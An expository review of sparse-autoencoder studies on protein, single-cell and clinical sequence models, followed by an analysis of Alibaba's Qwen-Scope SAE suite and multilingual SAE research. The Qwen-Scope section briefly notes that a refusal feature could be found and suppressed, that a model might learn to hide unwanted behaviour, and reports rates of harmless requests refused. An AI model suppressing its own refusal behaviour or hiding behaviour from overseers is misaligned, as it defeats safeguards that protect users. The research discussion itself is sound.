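Two Stanford researchers, Simon and Zou, posted the best-known study, *InterPLM*, as a preprint in November 2024 and later published it in *Nature Methods*. They ran 5 million proteins through the smallest ESM-2 model and trained 20 SAEs on each of its six layers, using different settings. For each layer, they kept the SAE whose features best matched the labels in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts annotate by hand. The labels covered 433 concepts, including binding sites, structural motifs and whole domains (stretches of a protein that fold or work as a unit).

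Scoring a match took some care, because features are often much narrower than labels. One feature responded to just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Whenever it was active it was inside such a domain, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore counted errors per amino acid and successes per domain:

precision = labelled amino acids where the feature is on / all amino acids where it is on

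recall = domains where the feature is on at least once / all domains with the label

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under the ordinary definition of recall, the recombinase feature has an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.011 / 1.011, or about 0.02. Its F1 is 1 under the paper's definition because it found all 45 domains in the test set. A feature still needs high precision to score well. For example, a feature that is active on every glycine, one of the most common amino acids, would hit almost every kinase domain, but if only 3% of glycines lie in kinase domains, its F1 for "kinase" is about 0.06.

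Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on each of two sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, and the features in one layer covered up to 143 concepts. By the same test, at most 46 of the model's own neurons in a layer matched, and these covered 15 concepts.

About 25% of the features matched a concept in the best layer (2,548 of 10,240), compared with 14% of the neurons (46 of 320), a much smaller gap than the difference in raw counts. The wider range of concepts matched by the features is probably the stronger result, although an SAE with 32 times as many units also has 32 times as many chances to match each concept.

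### What the InterPLM controls rule out

Simon and Zou included a random baseline that many later studies lack. They shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained SAEs on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the features still matched single amino acids, presumably because information about the input letters survives the shuffling. None matched a more complex biological concept, so matches to those concepts depend on something ESM-2 learned in training.

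But this control shuffles the model's weights and trains the SAE normally, so it doesn't test whether an SAE with frozen random directions would also have matched 143 concepts. When Korznikov and colleagues froze random parts of the SAE, several scores hardly fell.

The second set of proteins guards against chance matches, but perhaps not against features that only detect a protein family. Related proteins have similar sequences and usually the same labels. Simon and Zou drew their proteins at random and don't describe preventing related proteins from being split between the two sets, so a feature that detects one family could match the label in both sets without responding to the function the label names.

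Simon and Zou also tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. Collagen, the protein in tendons and skin, has a glycine at every third position, and three of the features respond to that pattern. Simon and Zou took the sequence MGPP_PP, in which the blank is three places after the glycine (G), and used NNsight to increase the activation of those features at the glycine only. The model then gave glycine a higher probability in the blank. Three other features, which respond to glycine anywhere, changed the prediction only at the position where their activation was increased. The steering experiment was well designed, though it tested about the simplest pattern available.

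Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature, which marks an amino acid in a short motif called the "Nudix box", was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif but another database, InterPro, does. Simon and Zou found a similar case for an enzyme domain. They also proposed new binding sites in a third group of proteins and said these would need further validation. They concluded that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but these few examples aren't enough to show that it happens often.

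On PREreview, a website for public reviews of preprints, outside readers raised this point among several others. A biologist with an unlabelled protein would normally run BLAST, a standard search for similar sequences, and copy the labels of its relatives. The reviewers asked whether BLAST would have found the missing Nudix label too. If so, the feature adds little in practice. They also asked:

- whether features stay active when the sequence changes slightly, and whether a "binding site" feature switches off in related proteins that have lost the function;
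- how steering would work for something harder than repeated glycines, such as generating protein kinases;
- why the study used only the smallest ESM-2 model, when performance appears to improve up to 150 million parameters.

The question about relatives that have lost a function is probably the most useful, because the answer would distinguish a feature that detects the function from one that detects only the family.

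### Several groups at once

In August 2025, MIT announced a study from Bonnie Berger's group that had just appeared in PNAS, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025). MIT News called it the first use of sparse autoencoders on protein language models in its article *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

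By then InterPLM had been public for nine months, and at least three other groups had posted similar work. Adams and colleagues, at Columbia University and the company Ginkgo Bioworks, posted theirs on 8 February 2025. The same month, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini, at a research institute in Trieste, posted *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which covers the same small ESM-2 model that Simon and Zou had used. In March, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) extended the method to the 3-billion-parameter model inside the structure predictor ESMFold.

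MIT's statement is wrong according to the public record, but journals take months to review a paper, and Berger's group may well have started before it could have read the others. In *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, a report for *The Scientist*, Lius quotes James Fraser, a biophysicist who was not involved in the study. Fraser described it more accurately as "among the first in a group of similar papers". Adams and colleagues likewise called InterPLM "concurrent" with their own work. They had used computing time from a 2024 hackathon for an early version of that work.

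So much overlap within a few months is good evidence that the method spreads easily. Researchers could use it without permission or advice from an AI laboratory because the instructions for training an SAE were public, ESM-2 was free to download, and one graphics processor was enough for the smaller models.

Researchers who adopted the method also reused specific design choices. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 study of small antibodies, uses the InterPLM design, including its 10,240 features. For *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, a genomics group trained SAEs on Evo 2, a language model of DNA. They tried 31 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity but took activations from layer 26, which the interpretability company Goodfire had used earlier. A layer that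 suited Goodfire's purpose may not be the best for spotting errors in genome data.

### Families, helices and heat

Adams and colleagues studied a much larger ESM-2 model, with 650 million parameters, and found that many features each respond to a single protein family. One was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that help bacteria resist penicillin, but barely active on similar helices in other proteins. They counted a feature as family-specific if it could identify members of a family with an F1 score above 0.7, and they clustered the proteins by similarity so that close relatives wouldn't dominate the test. They found more of these features when they made the SAE sparser or its dictionary larger, so the list of features depends partly on the SAE's settings.

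They also compared linear probes on SAE features with a simpler method, linear probes on the raw activations. The two did about equally well on four tasks, including predicting where in the cell a protein ends up and how much heat it can withstand. The SAE probes did slightly better in most layers at predicting local structure, such as helices. SAEs did worse in the language-model comparisons, where raw activations usually gave better results.

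The advantage of the SAE probe is that researchers can interpret its largest weights. For proteins that belong in the cell nucleus, some of the top features marked known short sequences that direct proteins there. For heat resistance, the probe relied mostly on counts of particular amino acids. In an early layer, the top feature for "helix" just detected proline, which often sits at the ends of helices. The last two findings are useful checks of the model because they suggest that some of its predictions rely on crude cues.

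Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose which features to discuss partly because those features were easy to interpret. They could not interpret other predictive features. One predictor for proteins in cell membranes responded mainly to runs of the amino acid alanine, which might reflect unknown biology, a bias in the data or a fault in the SAE.

Gujral and colleagues had Claude compare their features with what biologists know about each protein and write a description. According to MIT News, the features most often represented protein families and functions such as metabolic processes. The team also trained transcoders to follow how information changes between layers. Fraser liked the study but doubted the approach, telling Lius, "We've got AI interpreting AI." Simon and Zou had used Claude in much the same way, but they also tested its descriptions. They gave Claude a description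 and some facts about new proteins and had it predict how strongly the feature would respond. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72 over 1,200 features.

### Steering an enzyme

Protein engineers most want to use features to design better proteins. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, presented at ICML in 2025, describes an attempt to do this with alpha-amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. The attempt used ZymCTRL, a model that generates new enzyme sequences one amino acid at a time.

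The researchers trained SAEs on about a billion tokens of enzyme sequences, then trained them further on alpha-amylase variants whose activity had been measured in a laboratory. They used sparse regression to find features associated with high or low activity. While ZymCTRL generated new sequences, they either held a high-activity feature at its highest observed value (clamping) or set a low-activity feature to zero (ablation). For comparison, they used a simpler steering method that adds the difference between the average activations of high-activity and low-activity variants.

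Median activity, relative to a reference enzyme, was 1.045 without steering, 1.139 with clamping, 1.051 with ablation and 1.058 with the simpler method. Clamping therefore raised the median by about 0.09, and the other two methods raised it by about 0.01 each. The paper's text gives larger gains, which its medians don't support. Of 45 interventions, 11 changed the results significantly, and only 4, all of them clamping, raised the median. With 45 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about two significant results.

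A bigger problem is that nobody made the enzymes. A second neural network, trained on the laboratory data, predicted all these activities. Steering can produce sequences for which that network is unreliable, so a higher prediction may not mean a more active enzyme. The paper's most striking result has a similar weakness. The researchers also trained ZymCTRL by reinforcement learning to raise predicted activity, then examined which amino acids it favored. Swapping in just one of these raised predicted activity by 0.946, about ten times the gain from clamping. But training had rewarded the model for high predicted activity, so the amino acids it favored would score well whether or not they improve a real enzyme. The paper leaves experimental tests to future work.

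### Half the features have labels, and few follow the wiring

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT, two of the best known, were each trained on roughly 30 million cells. For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained 30 SAEs, one for each layer of both models. He worked alone at the University of Tübingen, without outside funding and on Apple hardware.

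The two atlases contain 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features. To label a feature, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes on which it was most active overlapped with any gene set in five databases more than expected by chance. For example, if a database lists 200 of 20,000 genes as involved in cell division, 20 genes picked at random would include 0.2 of them on average, and the probability of including four or more is below 1 in 20,000. After correction for multiple comparisons, 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features had at least one label.

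Kendiukhov set out to test a weakness in the labels. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so a model that had learned only which genes are active together would also produce features with clear labels. Biologists care more about which genes control which. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a model that had learned which genes they control should represent what happens when one of these proteins disappears.

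The test used published data from CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a technique that turns down a chosen gene without cutting the DNA. It worked as follows:

1. Take 20 cells in which CRISPRi has turned down one gene, run them through Geneformer, and record the SAE features at layer 11.
2. Compare them with untreated cells and list the features whose strength changed significantly.
3. If the gene codes for a transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those features include more of the factor's known targets than chance would allow.
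4. Repeat for 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets.

Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one of Geneformer's features in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the factor's known target genes for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%). Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success. The features usually change when the cell does, but they can seldom be used to identify the genes that a transcription factor controls.

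The SAE may have caused the low count, because it was trained on only one line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of those cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. The count rose from 3 to 5 of 48, but the five included none of the original three. He concludes that the model, not the SAE, is the bottleneck.

That conclusion seems plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. The second SAE had the same design, size and sparsity as the first, and Kendiukhov didn't test whether a simple probe could find regulation in the raw activations. On average only 2.5 features responded to each gene, so he was looking for targets among about 50 top genes. The database of known targets is also incomplete, as he points out. His companion study of attention in the two models did point to the same conclusion.

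Some of the atlas's more impressive numbers deserve less weight. Kendiukhov reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the axes along which the data vary most. He counted a feature as visible if its cosine with one of the top 50 axes was above 0.7. If features are perpendicular, their squared cosines with any one axis add up to at most 1, and since 0.7² = 0.49, at most two features can exceed the threshold for each axis. So at most about 100 of a layer's 4,608 features could have counted as visible, and the invisible share had to be about 98% or higher. His claim that the model packs over 70 concepts into each dimension adds up the features of all 18 layers. Within one layer the ratio is 4, which he set when he chose the dictionary size.

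Kendiukhov also switched off 50 well-labelled Geneformer features one at a time. The model's outputs changed a median of 2.36 times as much for genes that fit the feature's label as for other genes. Part of this difference follows from the method, because each label came from the genes where the feature was most active, and removing the feature directly affects those same genes. The same experiment on scGPT showed no such difference (a ratio of 0.98), possibly because he had to substitute a constant for the real gene activity. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* extends this work by tracing how features influence each other.

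### Features in hospital records

A hospital patient's record can also be represented as a sequence of tokens for events such as a diagnosis, a drug, or a blood test result in the top fifth. FlatASCEND, a small model with 14.5 million parameters, learns to predict the next event in such sequences. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs with 3,072 features on each of FlatASCEND's layers.

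Some features seem to match patterns a doctor would recognise. One combines high troponin (a sign of heart damage) with a high white blood cell count, and it predicted death better than any other single feature. Another responds to three kinds of drug that intensive care units use to sedate patients on ventilators. These features could reasonably be called biomarkers, measurable signs of a patient's condition or prospects.

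Sainsbury and colleagues warn that individual SAE features are "not robust biomarkers" in any useful sense, only statistical properties of what the model has learned. They trained the SAEs with three different seeds and matched the features between runs. At layer 6, where the features discussed here come from, only 21% had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every pair of runs. The share fell steadily with depth, from 42% at the input, where many features detect only one kind of event, to 20% at the last layer. Another hospital that repeated the training would probably not get the same troponin feature, so it couldn't check a threshold that the first hospital had set on that feature.

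Sainsbury and colleagues compare their 21% with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a large language model, and suggest that their model's small size explains the gap. This is doubtful because the smaller model in Paulo and Belrose's results had the higher rate, although its SAEs were smaller too. The measures also differ, since Sainsbury and colleagues matched only decoder directions but required agreement across three runs. A shortage of data might matter more, because the outpatient dataset behind the 21% has just 19,000 patients, and features can take far longer to settle than the reconstruction does.

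The instability wouldn't matter much if the features predicted deaths unusually well. At first they seemed to. With the complete record, a simple classifier on SAE features predicted deaths in one intensive care dataset with an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.967 for the raw activations. But a complete record includes the patient's last hours, with events such as orders for comfort care that give the answer away. When Sainsbury and colleagues cut the records off earlier, the advantage disappeared:

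| Dataset and period observed | Raw activations | SAE features | Counts of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, intensive care, 48 hours | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care, 48 hours | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, outpatients, 1 year | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.785 |

In two of the three datasets, the SAE did worse than simply counting how often each event appears in the record, which needs no neural network at all. (The INSPECT row rests on only 41 deaths.)

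The team also tried to show that some features do causal work. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, and FlatASCEND's simulated patients show this effect. If certain features carry the link, removing them should weaken it. The usual way of removing a feature replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which adds an error of about 10% and can swamp the effect of one feature. Sainsbury and colleagues instead kept the original activation h and added only the change:

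h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z),

where z holds the feature strengths before the edit and z′ those after it. If nothing changes, h′ equals h exactly. This cut the noise about 86-fold, and any group that edits features can use the same trick.

The results were still inconclusive. In three of four experiments, removing the INR features had a larger effect than removing the same number of random features did on average, but the effect never fell outside the range for the random sets. In the experiment where the effect was largest relative to the random average, at 3.1 to 1, removing the INR features strengthened the warfarin effect, contrary to the hypothesis. Each experiment used only 10 to 20 random sets. With 10, a result more extreme than all of them would still occur by chance 1 time in 11, so it could not reach the 5% significance level. Sainsbury and colleagues report these results and limitations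 openly.

### Which checks each study made

| Study | Random baseline | Repeats with new seeds | Intervention | Simpler method | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, proteins | Yes, shuffled network | No; 20 settings per layer | Yes, glycine steering with controls | Single neurons, not BLAST | Yes, but not seeds |
| Adams and colleagues, proteins | None in the main text | No; varied size, sparsity and layer | Steered family features | Yes, probes on raw activations | Yes, including dependence on training data |
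| *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* | Unsteered model, no random features | No | Yes, scored by another model | Yes, average-difference steering | Modest effects, no laboratory test |
| Kendiukhov, single cells | None for the labels | No; one SAE on other tissues | Yes, 50 features, plus CRISPRi data | SVD | Yes, six, but not seeds |
| Sainsbury and colleagues, records | Random features, no untrained network | Yes, three seeds | Yes, not significant | Yes, raw activations and event counts | Yes, at length |

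Gujral and colleagues are missing from the table because the two news accounts describe how they labelled features but not how they tested them. The biology studies tested interventions more often than the medical studies of concept activation vectors, where only one group in five edited an image. However, they repeated runs less often, and only one of the five biology studies compared seeds, although a second run on models this small takes very little compute.

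### From a database label to the laboratory

A match with a database label is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence in these studies, because it shows only that a feature and a label tend to occur in the same places. An intervention on the model is stronger because it shows that the model uses the feature. Neither can establish anything about living cells with certainty. That requires an experiment, or at least the results of one, such as the CRISPRi data Kendiukhov used. Labels and experiments can give very different results. In Geneformer, about half of the features had a label, while 6% of the transcription factors passed the experimental test.

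A feature that matches no database label may still be real, because the databases are incomplete. Databases such as ELM list only a few hundred of the short motifs that proteins use to bind, fold and react, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025). Even a feature that matches a label well may still mix several concepts. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for building biological labels into the SAE's training. Doing so should make features easier to name, but the number of matches is then no longer independent evidence that the SAE works.

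A feature's label can also be accurate for some organisms but not others. The Evo 2 paper reported a feature for prophages, viral DNA that has settled in a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on its own set of genomes. The feature identified prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2. That is respectable for a feature that was not trained to find prophages, but a biologist could not have known from the label alone which genomes it would be unreliable on.

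None of the five studies in the table made a new prediction from a feature and then confirmed it in the laboratory. Simon and Zou confirmed their missing labels in another database. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* comes closest to laboratory confirmation. It uses existing measurements from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes a very large number of variants of one protein and measures how well each works. The researchers matched features to labels such as "ATP binding site" and counted the positions at which a mutation silenced a feature that was active in the normal protein. The more positions it silenced, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory measurements, which the researchers had not used in training.

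Adams and colleagues trained a probe to predict which human proteins hamster cells can produce, which matters to drug makers. The feature that best predicted failure activated on a site that binds ATP, the cell's fuel. They suggest that proteins with this site disrupt the cell's metabolism by interacting with its ATP. A laboratory could test this hypothesis directly by mutating the site in a few of the proteins that failed and checking whether the cells then produce them.

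## Qwen-Scope and sparse autoencoders as development tools

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba wants to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to build better models. Biologists train SAEs to learn about proteins and cells, and the American and British laboratories that made the method popular mostly wanted to understand their models. On 30 April 2026, the Qwen team released a suite of SAEs for its own open-weight models, and the next month *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described four uses for it. None of these was "dramatically new in concept", as the blog AI Beat (2026) pointed out, but few developers had tried them together on one widely used family of models.

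### What Alibaba released

Qwen-Scope covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. It has 14 groups of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), two per model, and each group has one SAE for the residual stream at every layer. The models have 272 layers in total, so there are 544 SAEs. All use the TopK rule and keep 50 or 100 features per token. Six of the seven models are base versions, which were not trained as chatbots.

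Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active per token. Each of its activation vectors has 2,048 numbers, the same as in the smallest Qwen3 model in the suite, so the same kind of SAE works. The team also trained wider SAEs for these two models, with about 128,000 features each.

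Alibaba Cloud says it trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' own training data. Google used at least eight times as many tokens for each SAE in its 2024 suite. The Qwen team's data is in-house, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly.

Chinese groups had released SAEs before. In October 2024, three months after Google's first suite, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published Llama Scope, which covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers were still using it in the autumn of 2026, for example in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) and *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026).

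### Steering without instructions

The Qwen team gives two examples of steering. In the first, a model answering an English prompt drifted into Chinese. The team ranked the features by how strongly they activated, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. In the second, amplifying a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

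These are single examples, with no success rate over many prompts and no comparison with a written instruction such as "continue in classical Chinese". That comparison matters because written instructions worked better than steering in Wu and colleagues' tests. Control without written instructions, which Alibaba Cloud lists as a highlight of the suite, is an advantage only where instructions fail, as they may when a model occasionally slips into Chinese.

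### Finding redundant test questions

Developers run many benchmarks on each new version of a model, and some of the questions test the same thing. For example, GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has a question about what percentage of a person's thread is blue, and MATH, a harder set, has one about what percentage of a person's socks are red. Developers can measure redundancy directly by running many models on a benchmark and checking how small a random subset of its questions still ranks the models in the same order.

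The Qwen team's shortcut needs only one model. It records which features are active at the last token of each question, and gives a benchmark of N questions the score

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F,

where F is the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of them that n randomly chosen questions activate. Suppose three questions activate features {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Then F = 3, the c's are 0.67, 0.89 and 1, and the score is 0.85. If the questions activate {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} instead, F = 6 and the score is only 0.33.

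Across 17 benchmarks, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the direct measure, which the team calculated from 26 model checkpoints. That is a strong result, but the team didn't report how well the number of questions alone would have predicted the direct measure. Both measures tend to rise with benchmark size. If 500 questions are enough to rank the models, they are half of a small benchmark but a tiny fraction of a large one. The team mentions exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy. Comparing the questions' wording would have been another easy baseline.

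The team also compared benchmarks with each other. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH does. The team concludes that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K. This seems premature, because MATH doesn't activate the other 37% of GSM8K's features and the team doesn't report testing whether dropping GSM8K changes the ranking of models.

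### Sorting and writing training data

The third use begins with a filter for toxic text. For each of 13 languages, the team took 4,000 labelled examples, half of them toxic, and calculated for every feature

Δ = (share of toxic texts where it is active) − (share of clean texts where it is active).

They kept up to ten features with the largest Δ at one layer, and labelled a new text toxic if any of those features was active anywhere in it. On 1,000 new English texts, the best layer had an F1 score above 0.90 in both models tested, compared with 0.67 for labelling every text toxic. Features chosen using English worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

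With a tenth of the labelled examples, the SAE rule kept about 99% of its performance, which is useful for languages with little labelled data. But the same labels and the model's activations are enough to train a linear probe in seconds, and the team tried neither a probe nor a trained toxicity classifier. Given the results at Google DeepMind, a probe would be the first comparison to make. The SAE rule does let a moderator see which feature flagged a text, and at which word.

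The team also used features to decide what new training data to write. They looked for safety-related features that no example in a sample of existing safety data had activated. A language model then wrote prompts from the descriptions of those features, and the team kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. The new data reached 99.74% of the target features, which isn't surprising after that selection. The better test is what happened when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures:

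| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 chosen by feature | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Here the team did include the right simple comparison, synthetic safety data written without the features. Accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The model complied with harmful requests slightly more often, so the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless ones. The increase in harmful compliance may be chance, since the percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests only about 200 prompts of each kind. The drop in needless refusals is too large to be chance.

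Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly 15-fold improvement in data efficiency, a figure that presumably comes from comparing 8,000 examples with 120,000. The larger set still did slightly better on accuracy and on harmful requests.

### Training a model not to slip into Chinese

The best-tested use predates Qwen-Scope. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied models that unexpectedly switch language, for example by putting Chinese words into a Thai or Arabic answer. They found that the Chinese feature's pre-activation (its value before the SAE sets negative numbers to zero) was unusually high just before a switch to Chinese. Subtracting that feature's direction made switches less common, while subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect.

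Doing this every time the model runs is awkward, so they built it into fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the error in predicting the next token. They added a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of max(0, f − α).

Here f is the Chinese feature's pre-activation on text in another language, and α is its usual average for that language. If α is 1.2 and f reaches 3.0, the feature adds 1.8 to the average penalty. If f is 0.5, it adds nothing. The model therefore learns to keep the feature from rising above its usual level. The finished model runs without an SAE.

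Deng and colleagues tested this on five models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, using Gemma Scope for Google's and Llama Scope for Meta's. They tried to prevent switches into Chinese, Russian and Korean, with two sizes of training set for each. Switching fell by more than half in 23 of the 30 combinations of model, language and training set size, but in only 5 of the 10 for Chinese. With the larger training set, the share of responses containing unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.96% to 0.66% in Qwen3-8B.

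The experiments also included two methods that need no SAE. One penalises the model for giving probability to tokens in the unwanted language, and the other uses reinforcement learning to reward it for staying in the right one. The feature-based term beat both in 28 of the 30 cases, though for Chinese in Qwen3-8B the margin was small (0.66% against 0.70% for each). Scores on other tasks mostly rose or fell by less than three points. These results are good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence that it needs an SAE. The main comparison doesn't test a direction made by subtracting the average activation on other languages from the average on Chinese text, which might do as well.

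The Qwen team used features differently to stop endless repetition, a fault so rare that it seldom appears during ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppressing the repetition features risked damaging useful repetition, because the same features are active when a model correctly repeats a user's question. So the team amplified them in one sample response per group, which made the model repeat itself and produced a bad example to penalise in training. On about 10,000 test prompts, repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models. The team didn't try simpler ways of making bad examples, such as pasting the same sentence many times.

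*Qwen-Scope* explains why the team's first attempt, steering models towards better answers, failed. Steering alone couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. Reduced fluency hardly matters, though, in a response that the model is being trained to avoid.

### Seeds, baselines and an outside test

*Qwen-Scope* describes the effects of the repetition training on other benchmarks as mixed, and cautions that activating more safety features doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. But it includes no repeats with different seeds, no SAEs with frozen random parts, and no scores for how well the SAEs reconstruct activations.

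Missing seeds hardly matter for the fine-tuning, because a developer can count how often the finished model switches to Chinese. They matter more for monitoring a model with these features and for the benchmark scores, which depend on which features happen to be in the dictionary. Each of the five dense models has two sets of SAEs with the same number of features but different sparsity, so users can at least check whether a feature appears in both.

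Delisle and Tan later measured the SAEs' reconstruction independently. When they ran the SAEs on all tokens, the error outside the first principal component was typically 99 times the total error, so the usual score was close to meaningless. The cause was massive activations, which the Qwen team reports are most common at the first token, especially in the two dense Qwen3 models. The team had removed them during training without stating the cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Each removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. Anyone using the suite should therefore apply a similar filter.

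### Improving models and making them safe

Google DeepMind's post on Gemma Scope 2 presents the suite as help for "the AI safety community". Alibaba Cloud describes interpretability as a possible core engine of "model evolution" and emphasises lower costs and fewer bad responses. The companies also differ on when the method is ready. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind called SAEs an immature technique with many open problems to solve before people could rely on their applications, but Alibaba went ahead with those applications.

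The purposes of developers and safety researchers overlap. The Qwen team trained a model to handle harmful requests better, and it suggests that others use Qwen-Scope to look for deception and hidden objectives. But a developer can stop once the unwanted behaviour becomes rare, while a safety researcher also has to ask whether the model has only learned to hide it. None of the four uses tests for this. People can also misuse the tools by finding a refusal feature and suppressing it.

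Alibaba tries to prevent misuse through terms that forbid using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, and generating content that violates "socialist core values". Read literally, the first rule might exclude some of the commercial development the suite is meant for. Google's licence for Gemma Scope 2 allows commercial use.

### Who has used it

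Neuronpedia has put Qwen-Scope features online, including those for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, on its page *Qwen Scope*. Delisle and Tan's test is another documented use. Several other projects on Qwen models needed SAEs that the suite didn't provide, or trained their own anyway:

- *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) left out SAE experiments on the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because its researchers found no suitable open SAE.
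- The researchers behind *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models towards refusal, trained SAEs for two Qwen3.5 models, one of which Qwen-Scope already covers.
- *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is an independent set for a newer model, trained only on programming text. Its maker uses the features to help train a draft model, a small network that guesses a larger model's next tokens to make it faster.

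A second group at Alibaba, working with the Beijing Institute of Technology, built another SAE suite at about the same time. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, which Qwen-Scope lacks. The group used public text and reported reconstruction scores, so outsiders will find its work easier to check. In June 2026 it promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

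## Interpretability research in and for Africa and Asia

Alibaba built its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its own models, using its own data. Most researchers in Africa and Southeast Asia work with models and tools that companies elsewhere released, and those tools often work best for English.

Research on under-served languages is not always done where those languages are spoken. For example, a study of Hindi can come from Germany, and one of Bulgarian from Indonesia. Studying more languages shows whether a method works outside English, but only the researchers' locations show whether the skills have spread. Location is still a rough guide, because a university address doesn't show which languages someone speaks, and the UN's list of the Global South includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are both rich. The studies described here also don't show how much of this research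 is done in India or Latin America.

### Features for a single language

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond to only one language. Three of the six authors work at Universitas Indonesia and three at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. They mainly studied Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 1B, using ready-made sparse autoencoders from EleutherAI.

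For every feature, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each language. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where pₖ is the rescaled share for language k. Low entropy means that the feature is concentrated in a few languages. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of Thai tokens, 2% of Hindi tokens and 1% of English tokens. The rescaled shares are 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.36. If the feature were equally common in all three languages, the entropy would be 1.10.

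A feature counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts, and less than half as often in any other language. Of roughly two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers.

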